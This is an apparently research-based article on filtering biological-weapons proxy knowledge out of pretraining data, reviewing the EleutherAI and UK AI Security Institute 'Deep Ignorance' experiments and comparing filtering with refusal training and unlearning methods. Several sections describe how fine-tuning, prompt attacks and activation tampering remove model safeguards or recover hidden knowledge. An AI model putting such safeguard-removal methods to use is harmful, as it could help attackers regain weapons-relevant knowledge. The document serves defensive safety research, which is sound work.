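# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data: the work of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI labs

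## How a model learns hazardous knowledge and how it can be removed

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen documents or words from the text on which a language model first trains, so that the model never learns what they contain. So far its main use is to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most of the published work concerns biology. In August 2025 EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies openly available language models, published a set of filtering experiments with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the University of Oxford. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a separate experiment within two weeks. Other developers, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, report filtering of this kind in models they have released.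 The main argument for filtering is that the alternatives work poorly once an attacker has a copy of the model.

### From raw text to released weights

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. During pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and large models now pretrain on trillions of them. The model picks up facts by learning to predict text. To predict the next word of a virology paper well, it has to learn some virology, and a crawl of the internet includes virology papers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI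 Safety*, thought it "nearly impossible" to remove all the dangerous material from a collection of that size.

Many developers follow pretraining with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, in which high-quality and specialist text makes up a larger share of the training data. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2026), the conference version of the EleutherAI and UK AISI work, the models went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and then 50 billion of annealing. Annealing can affect a model's hazardous knowledge more than its length suggests, because scientific papers are the kind of text developers add at this stage.

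Fine-tuning, the last stage, is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. It changes the model's weights in the same way as pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

Some developers keep a model's weights private, and others release them. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own systems, and customers can use the model only through the company's interfaces. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and this arrangement helped the company discover the misuse and ban the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, can't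 monitor use in this way or recall the copies.

Open-weight models still have advantages. They are cheap to use, researchers can study their internals, and users can keep private data on their own machines. CBS News also reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on closed ones had misclassified its forensic work as an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary models.

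### Blocking what the model knows

The common safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model's weights and try to block its use. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples in which the assistant declines a harmful request. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that screen what the user types and what the model returns. Both safeguards give some protection on a closed model, although users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a refusal.

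Classifiers can't stop someone who holds the weights, because they are separate software that whoever runs the model can leave out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a little more fine-tuning undoes it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts early experiments in which Lermen and colleagues undid the refusal training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A second group needed only about a hundred examples to undo refusal training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a user may remove the safeguard without meaning to. Another group removed the protections from a closed model through its provider's paid fine-tuning service. A provider can monitor or withdraw such a service, but it can't control fine-tuning once the weights are public.

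Those experiments date from 2023, but more recent evidence suggests that safeguards are still easy to remove. Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and her team recently tested several open-weight models. In an October 2026 interview, she described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available, and the removal of their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She did not name the models or give prices, so her finding cannot be compared directly with the $200 figure.

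Guerra also warned against reading too much into it. Information from a model is one small step towards an attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, then build, test and release an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated users. Filtering, like any safeguard on a model's knowledge, can take away at most one of the several aids such a person would need.

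Developers publish little about how well their safeguards resist tampering. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none.

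### Testing for knowledge that nobody should publish

Researchers need a test to find out whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge, but a test with direct questions about bioweapons would itself be hazardous. They usually test for proxy knowledge instead, which is fairly harmless expert knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of this type, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do, the middle is expert virology, and the highest is instructions for a weapon. WMDP's questions cover only the middle level, which is knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of, or a component of the truly dangerous knowledge. The test relies on the assumption that a model without the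 middle level will also lack the highest.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Building the set cost more than $200,000. Because the questions are public, any laboratory can repeat another's measurement, which it cannot do with AI companies' private tests. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but the set used later is smaller. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

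Every question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly will score about 25%, and other scores should be read relative to that baseline. As a rough guide, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 64% then corresponds to knowing a little over half the answers, and a score of 30% to knowing about 7%. Pure guessing on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so any score between roughly 22.5% and 27.5% is compatible with knowing none of the answers.

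WMDP tests the forget domain, the subject a safeguard should make the model know less about. Researchers also have to test the retain domain, the abilities that should stay intact, because a model that had lost all its abilities would also score 25% on WMDP. A common test for this is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist an attacker. They are more careful about high scores, since a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps of a project. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model will also look more capable than it is if its training text resembled the test items. The inference from a low score seems sound for a model in its original state, but it turned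 out to be much less reliable for a model that someone had altered to lower the score.

### Removing knowledge after training

Post-hoc unlearning covers any method that tries to remove or block knowledge after the model has learned it. Typically, the developer trains the finished model further to perform badly on text from a "forget" domain while preserving its performance on text from a "retain" domain. Łucki and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the hazardous data. RMU, a widely studied method from the WMDP project, disturbs the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer) when the model processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking similarly scrambles the activations on a forbidden topic.

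On the ordinary test these methods did very well. Then, in 2024 and early 2025, three groups checked whether the knowledge had really gone.

Łucki and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model whose score on WMDP-Bio had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget domain brought the score back to 62.4%, and fine-tuning on ten examples from outside that domain brought it to 61.6%. Five or ten examples cannot teach a model the answers to several hundred expert questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The group ran the same attacks on a model with plain refusal training and found that unlearning was about as easy to undo, although its proponents had presented it as a deeper safeguard than refusal.

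Relearning tests are arguably ambiguous, since fine-tuning on hazardous text both uncovers old knowledge and teaches new knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their study to separate the two effects. They define a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should be the same. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y should be zero, I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

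Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they estimated it. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were meant to forget, then tested them on others that no one could infer from the first group. Any improvement on the second group had to come from knowledge already in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy. Lucky guesses inflate this figure somewhat. Where the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still recover 36% of that accuracy by chance. The measured recovery was still much higher, and Deeb and Roger concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information.

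The broadest comparison came from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a group that included researchers from UK AISI. They applied eight unlearning methods to the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model and attacked each result in eleven ways, some through the prompt alone and some by tampering with the model's internals. A selection of their results on WMDP-Bio:

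| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking had the best overall balance between losing hazardous knowledge and preserving ability. It looks close to perfect to a user who can only type prompts, but it gives almost no protection against someone who has the weights. State-of-the-art methods stopped working within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text. TAR, a method built specifically to withstand fine-tuning, is the exception in the table, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently, so no developer could release it.

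O'Brien and colleagues surveyed this literature and found that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. These results are now old and come from small models, so methods may have improved since, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes current off-the-shelf safeguards as typically failing under tampering.

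### Keeping the knowledge out

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the hazardous data. A filtered model never saw that data, so if the filter worked, there is no hidden knowledge that a few examples could bring back. An attacker who has the weights must either collect the missing literature for adversarial fine-tuning or supply the relevant text through the prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could make good use of biology supplied in this second way.

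Researchers in 2024 did not expect much of filtering. Li and colleagues mentioned it but did not pursue it, because users might restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger called it impractical because the datasets are so large and pretraining would have to be run again. Cost also held back the research, since measuring a filter's effect requires training at least two models from scratch, one on filtered data and an otherwise identical one on unfiltered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the 2025 experiments, EleutherAI attributes the long neglect of filtering partly to this expense, which few academic or nonprofit teams could afford, and partly to companies' reluctance to disclose how they pretrain, for fear of competitors and copyright suits.

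How far the objection about fine-tuning applies depends on a safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how much further training, in steps, tokens or money, it takes to undo the safeguard. The 2025 filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while post-hoc methods had withstood only a few dozen or a few hundred steps. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cautions that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost of computing is therefore unlikely to stop anyone. Attackers may have more trouble gathering hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant, well-chosen scientific writing. EleutherAI accordingly claims that filtering resists attackers who are short of data, and does not expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good material.

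## How EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute built filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data for comparison and several on filtered data, all from scratch with the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens. They designed the filter to remove the proxy knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, so they could publish most of the details.

### A keyword search through 410 million documents

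The pretraining text consisted of about 410 million documents, all from a web crawl. Running an AI model on every document would take a lot of computing, so the filter first searches each one for words on a blocklist of technical terms. This search takes little computing and can run on ordinary processors.

To make the list, the team started from two collections that the WMDP project had put together, one of 24,453 scientific papers containing proxy knowledge and one of 66,360 papers on general biology. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, went through the first collection paper by paper and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term, taken alone, had to do with biological risk. The team then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences fell in the proxy papers, because a word that turns up in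 every kind of biology would flag far too much. That left 6,178 terms. (The paper's main text gives 24,453 as the number of papers behind the list. The appendix, which allows for papers held back for testing, gives 15,231.)

Documents with fewer than two listed terms go into the training set without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents and 91% of the annealing documents were in this group. In the full version of the filter, documents with two or more terms go to a second stage, where a classifier estimates how likely each one is to contain proxy knowledge.

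O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three snippets. A sentence identifying Albert Camus as a French-Algerian philosopher contains no listed term, so it stays. A reminder to cover your cough does contain one, so it goes to the classifier, which gives it a low probability, and it stays too. A sentence that begins to set out the steps for creating a disease agent also goes to the classifier, gets a high probability and drops out. (The snippets are simplified, since the real rule requires two terms.)

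The blocklist caught 98% of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but it also flags many harmless documents. The team had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. Going by the paper's counts, Llama judged that only about 11% of them contained proxy knowledge. A filter that deleted every flagged page would therefore remove roughly eight harmless pages for each relevant one.

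### The second stage

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each proxy paper three times, in formats that included lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added the web pages that the larger Llama had labelled. As examples of what to keep, they used papers on general biology, cybersecurity, physics, economics and law.

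ModernBERT can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software cuts long documents into pieces. It removes the whole document if the classifier gives any piece more than about a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge (the exact threshold is 0.0105). The labelling was also cautious, since the team instructed Llama to flag borderline cases and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID.

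These choices affected what the filter removed. Most of the annealing documents it removed were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology, as intended. But a random sample of the removed documents also included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. Translation exercises may also have caused errors, because the classifier was trained only on English. According to the paper, the false-positive rate is probably high, but nobody measured it on the actual training data because that would have required labelling a very large sample.

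### Strong and weak filters

The two main filtered models share the same pretraining data but differ in how the team filtered their annealing data. The Strong Filter uses only the blocklist in both stages and removes every document it flags. The Weak Filter also uses only the blocklist in pretraining, which accounts for most of its filtering, but adds the classifier in annealing, where it keeps nearly half of the flagged documents. The team also trained an Extra Weak version, which uses the classifier in both stages and removes a document only if the classifier's estimated probability that it contains proxy knowledge is above 0.5.

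| Filter | Method in pretraining | Method in annealing | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist | Blocklist | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra Weak | Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 0.94% | 2.02% |

For scale, 8.42% of the pretraining set is about 34.5 million documents.

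Filtering leaves less text to train on, which by itself would reduce a model's general knowledge. The team therefore trained the filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, so that they processed as much text in total as the comparison model. For the Weak Filter, the team also wanted to keep the share of scientific writing in annealing about the same, so it replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These documents use the vocabulary of the field but, by the classifier's estimate, lack the proxy knowledge, so they are a much better substitute than random web pages.

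### The models and their training text

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model from EleutherAI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a collection of English web pages that its makers had screened for quality. Half of the 50 billion annealing tokens were more DCLM pages. Another 23% came from scientific papers and 17% from Flan, a collection of tasks and questions with answers. Nearly all the rest came from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

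The team put more science into this mix than OLMo 2, the open model whose recipe it followed, so that the comparison model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the comparison model could answer about half of the questions in WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of its budget to train more filtered models. The comparison model scored 52.8% on the full test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 72.4%. The filters therefore had less knowledge to keep out than they would have in a commercial model.

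None of the models was fine-tuned as an assistant. They can't hold a conversation and often fall into repetition, but they have no refusal training, so a low score can't be the result of refusing to answer.

### What the filter cost

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives 6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

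The measured figure was higher, at about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, or 3.14 × 10²² in total, mainly because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a filter with both stages, applied to all the data, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the measured total (about 1.2% of the textbook estimate). The main text attributes this 0.83% to the classifier, but the appendix shows that it covers the whole pipeline, including making the classifier's training data. Rewriting the papers as lectures, exams and articles took half of the pipeline's computation. Running the finished classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training computation. The Weak Filter as used in the main experiments, with no classifier in pretraining, took 0.61%.

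Counting operations slightly understates the computing resources that filtering uses, because the count leaves out the word search, which runs on ordinary processors, and doesn't show how long the filter ties up a cluster. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the 15,600 or so needed to train one model. A developer has to filter a dataset only once, however many models it trains on the result. Filtering also takes a smaller share of the computation as models grow, because a larger model needs more computation for every token while the filter's work per document stays the same. Most of the research expense came from training so many models for comparison, under a $476,000 computing contract that covered all the pretraining runs.

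### Why ordinary multiple-choice scores mislead

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. The team found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It then gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. One of the three, Llama 3.3, had a reported training cutoff before the test was published, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

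A filtered model can learn tricks of this kind without seeing hazardous text. It can learn from any set of exam questions that long, specific answers tend to be right, and its score would then overstate its knowledge of the forget domain.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. For the "robust" version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. If the three models had guessed independently, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions.

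The robust version may be somewhat too strict, because a model can sometimes use its knowledge of virology to pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. On the 405 dropped questions, the comparison model scored 73.3% and the Strong Filter model 49.1%, a gap of 24 points, compared with about 8 points on the robust questions. If the dropped questions had tested only exam technique, removing biology text should have made little difference to those scores. On the full test, the comparison model scored 52.8%, the Strong Filter model 39.9% and the Weak Filter model 41.2%.

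The second version, which the team calls "cloze", is a fill-in test. The model sees the question without any options, and the software calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. The most probable one counts as its choice. Long answers need a correction here, because every additional token lowers the total probability. For example, an answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a total probability of 0.01, whereas an answer of ten tokens with 0.3 each has a total of about 0.000006, even though the model found each of its tokens likelier. The software therefore averages over the length of the answer:

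score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the question and the tokens before it. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't compare them, and most of the tricks stop working. The fill-in test is also much harder for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 46.3% on it, compared with 72.4% on the full test. A score near 25% on this version is less striking than it sounds, because even a capable model of this size doesn't score very far above that.

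Another possible explanation for the filtered models' lower scores was that the filters had removed exam-style biology questions, leaving the models merely worse at taking tests. To check, the team trained the comparison model and the Weak Filter model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, screened with the blocklist to remove anything suspicious. Both models gained about two points on the robust version, and the gap of nearly ten points remained.

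### Scores on the forget domain

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the comparison model, lists scores for 15 of the project's 18 models before any tampering. The main scores are below, in percent. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the others. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

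| Model | WMDP-Bio robust | WMDP-Bio cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered comparison | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong Filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak Filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 54.9 |

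Both filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the fill-in version, but above that level on the robust multiple-choice version. Corrected for lucky guesses, scores on the robust version were about 24% for the comparison model and 12% to 14% for the filtered models, so filtering roughly halved the knowledge this version can detect. O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filters as bringing WMDP-Bio close to random chance, which fits the fill-in scores much better than the multiple-choice ones. These scores can't show whether the remainder comes from biology that got past the filter or from exam tricks that still worked after the test was cleaned.

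The Strong Filter did not clearly beat the Weak one. It scored lower on the fill-in version and higher on the robust version, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's tables give slightly different results for the same models, such as 35.4% and 34.7% for the Strong Filter on the robust questions. Two other combinations, which used the classifier during pretraining, scored within about three points of these models on both versions.

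The Extra Weak filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. Its model still scored 38.0% on the robust version and 29.4% on the fill-in version, more than half of the Strong Filter's effect on each. Much of the relevant knowledge is apparently in a small set of documents that a classifier can identify with some confidence. The rest seems to be in the much larger body of text that the cautious filters removed, which also included documents about basketball and oil prices.

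Filtering only the scientific papers in annealing would not have been enough. The comparison model already scored 36.1% on the fill-in version at the end of pretraining, after training only on web pages, and annealing added almost nothing. Its robust score, however, rose from 38.3% to 43.0% during annealing. Training on the exam questions in Flan may explain part of that rise, but the filtered models had much the same training and gained only about one to two points, so the additional science probably contributed too.

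### Scores on the retain domain

Filtering did little damage to the models' other abilities. The Weak Filter model scored within half a point of the comparison model on MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag. The Strong Filter model scored 1.7 points lower than the comparison model on MMLU, a small difference but probably a real one, given the size of the test. This may be partly because it received no replacement science data during annealing.

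LAMBADA scores are too unstable here to show that filtering caused the Weak Filter model's seven-point lead on that test. The comparison model's score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during annealing, and the extra training on multiple-choice questions changed both models' scores by eight to ten points. LAMBADA also accounts for almost all of the Weak Filter model's higher average over the four general tests.

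Filtering could be expected to do unintended damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, since students and doctors need much of the same vocabulary that the blocklist targets. The overall MMLU score would barely reflect such damage. Only four of its 57 subjects concern biology, virology or medical genetics, and if all subjects counted equally, a loss of 20 points in those four would lower the total by just 1.4. The team therefore scored high-school and college biology separately, leaving virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. The paper presents the results as a bar chart without exact values and describes the effects on general performance, including biology, as minor. However, high-school and college questions are a lenient test, and they don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to someone working on vaccines or hospital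 infections, whose literature the filters removed in bulk.

### Where circuit breaking did better

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which it applied to the finished comparison model. One version added latent adversarial training (LAT), which repeatedly disturbs the model's internal activations to push it towards unwanted answers and trains it to resist.

On the robust questions, both versions of circuit breaking lowered scores more than either filter did, to 29.5% and 27.4%. On the fill-in questions, plain circuit breaking did worse than the filters, while the version with LAT tied with the Strong Filter at 24.4%. Plain circuit breaking also lowered the HellaSwag score by about five points, a loss that LAT mostly avoided. As long as nobody altered the model, circuit breaking with LAT suppressed the forget domain at least as well as filtering, and a developer can apply it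 to an existing model without repeating pretraining. Adding circuit breaking to the Weak Filter brought the robust score down to 25.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, but lowered the MMLU score by about three points.

The team tested two attacks that work through the prompt. In the simpler one, the attacker puts 16 solved questions before the real one, and circuit breaking resisted this better than filtering. In the other, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model answer correctly when placed at the start of the prompt. The filtered models resisted this attack better on average. Filtering had a clear advantage only when the team changed the models' weights.

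## How the filtered models held up against fine-tuning

To test the filters against an attacker who has the weights, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge. They trained for two passes through the collection, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and measured WMDP-Bio scores along the way. They attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice by adjusting only a small set of added ones, and averaged the results.

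The test is hard for a filter because the WMDP team took its questions from the same body of papers. To see how much the choice of text mattered, O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the comparison model and the Weak Filter model with documents the filter had removed from the annealing data. They used the 80,000 that the classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. At 150 million tokens of each, the WMDP papers raised scores more than the removed documents did, especially on the fill-in questions. O'Brien's team expects this difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

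### How much of the gap closed

Before the attack, the two filtered models scored eight or nine points below the comparison model on the robust questions and ten to twelve points below it on the fill-in ones. Fine-tuning raised every model's scores. The model with circuit breaking returned to the comparison model's level after a small amount of training, and adding LAT did not make circuit breaking as resistant as filtering. The filtered models improved more slowly. In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues describe them as "still noticeably worse" than the comparison model at the end. The paper shows the scores during the attack only in charts, so it gives no exact figure for the remaining gap.

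Others have reported the same result differently. A University of Oxford summary describes filtering as "surviving" 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which has several UK AISI authors, says it takes up to 10,000 steps "to recover the lost performance". The summary implies that filtering was still working when the attack stopped, while the paper implies that the attack had undone it by then.

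Both could be right if they use different baselines. The attack also improved the unfiltered model, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's starting score and still trail an unfiltered model that had gone through the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues count a filter as tamper-resistant if the score "remains below the baseline after tampering", but they don't say which baseline they mean. The unfiltered model's starting score is the one to use for judging when an attacker has regained what the filter took away, while its score after the attack is the one for judging whether the attacker would still have been better off with an unfiltered model. The safest reading is that the filters slowed the attack a great deal and that 10,000 steps undid at least part of their effect. The models are public, so other researchers can measure how much of the effect remained.

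The paper's claim that filtering improved on earlier safeguards by more than an order of magnitude also depends on the unit. It fits a count of training steps, since post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred, but the number of examples in a step can vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest attacks in ten earlier papers, and none processed more than about 64,000 examples, counting repeats, while their own processed 160,000, or 2.5 times as many. Most of the earlier safeguards had failed long before those attacks ended, so filtering's advantage may be larger than that ratio. The direct comparison is better evidence, because the models with circuit breaking went through the same attack and recovered the hazardous knowledge much sooner.

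### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The team repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. Both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change.

As with refusal training, a company could accidentally remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning a model on its customer records, and an attacker could remove it deliberately without finding any virology papers.

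The harmless test also gives the clearest evidence of what knowledge the models already contained. As in the earlier tests of unlearning, a jump in score after training on unrelated text suggests that the knowledge was already in the weights. The filtered models' scores stayed flat, as expected if the filter had kept the knowledge out. When those models later improved after training on the WMDP papers, they were probably learning most of the material for the first time.

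Filtering did worse than circuit breaking with LAT against one kind of tampering. The attack searches for a change to the model's internal activations that makes it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applies the same change to other questions. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change switched on general tricks for multiple-choice exams. That seems plausible, since a change fitted to 32 questions can't contain much virology. If so, some of the multiple-choice gains in the fine-tuning attacks could also come from exam technique.

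### Which unlearning methods the team compared

O'Brien and colleagues ran only circuit breaking, with and without LAT, and did not run RMU. They chose circuit breaking because it had done best in the comparison by Che and colleagues, and they added LAT because other work had found that it made such methods somewhat harder to undo.

The researchers left out TAR because it harms fluency and other abilities, takes a lot of computing, is delicate to run and had struggled against fine-tuning in earlier studies. They also consider circuit breaking with LAT a close relative of TAR. These are good reasons for a developer not to use TAR, but it had held up much better than circuit breaking under tampering in Che and colleagues' tests, so it might have come closer to filtering on this one measure. The experiment shows that filtering outlasted the best usable post-training method of early 2025 on one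 6.9-billion-parameter model, but not that it outlasts every form of unlearning.

The team also tried combining filtering with teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other replaced the hazardous content with nearly nonsensical references to basic cell biology. The team mixed these papers into the annealing data of models with the Strong Filter. Under attack, these models learned slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice questions, but they were no better protected overall, and their scores on proxy knowledge often went up. False papers can't teach correct answers, so the team suspects that the models became familiar with the vocabulary and used it to guess better. The team also thinks the errors were unlikely to give the model a coherent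 false belief, because they were introduced separately in each paper with no common story.

### Newer unlearning methods

Papers from 2026 report post-training methods that hold up longer than earlier ones, though mostly against much smaller attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers (2026)* tested an addition to an unlearning method called NPO on a seven-billion-parameter model. With NPO alone, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the relearning data, and relearning from 60 samples brought it to 63%. With the addition, the corresponding figures were 26% and 36%. That is a large improvement, but an attack using 60 samples is tiny next to one using 24,453 papers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks (2026)* also describes an add-on that consistently lowers accuracy after relearning, even when the compared models start from the same score.

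*RepSelect (2026)* compares a new unlearning method with five others on two models of eight and nine billion parameters. It measures the probability that the model recalls the right answer to a WMDP-Bio question. For the Llama model, this probability was 0.160 before unlearning and 0.017 after RepSelect, while the other five methods left it between 0.136 and 0.160. Those methods may look weak partly because the researchers chose every method's settings to make the effect last under fine-tuning, which can make the initial effect smaller. An attack adapted to the methods recovered little of the knowledge after any of them, but ordinary fine-tuning recovered more.

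Two other papers are less encouraging. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety (2026)* fine-tuned unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 255 others. Once the researchers had tried enough attack settings, none of the well-known methods they tested prevented relearning, though only some of those methods are claimed to. *Beyond Forgetting (2026)* found that attacks on the weights often restored unlearned models to nearly their original accuracy. A method can therefore look durable because its developers attacked it with too few settings. The same could be true of filtering, so EleutherAI has invited others to attack its models.

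None of these results compares a new unlearning method with a filtered model under the same long attack, so we can't tell from them whether unlearning has caught up with filtering.

### Starting again with a new model

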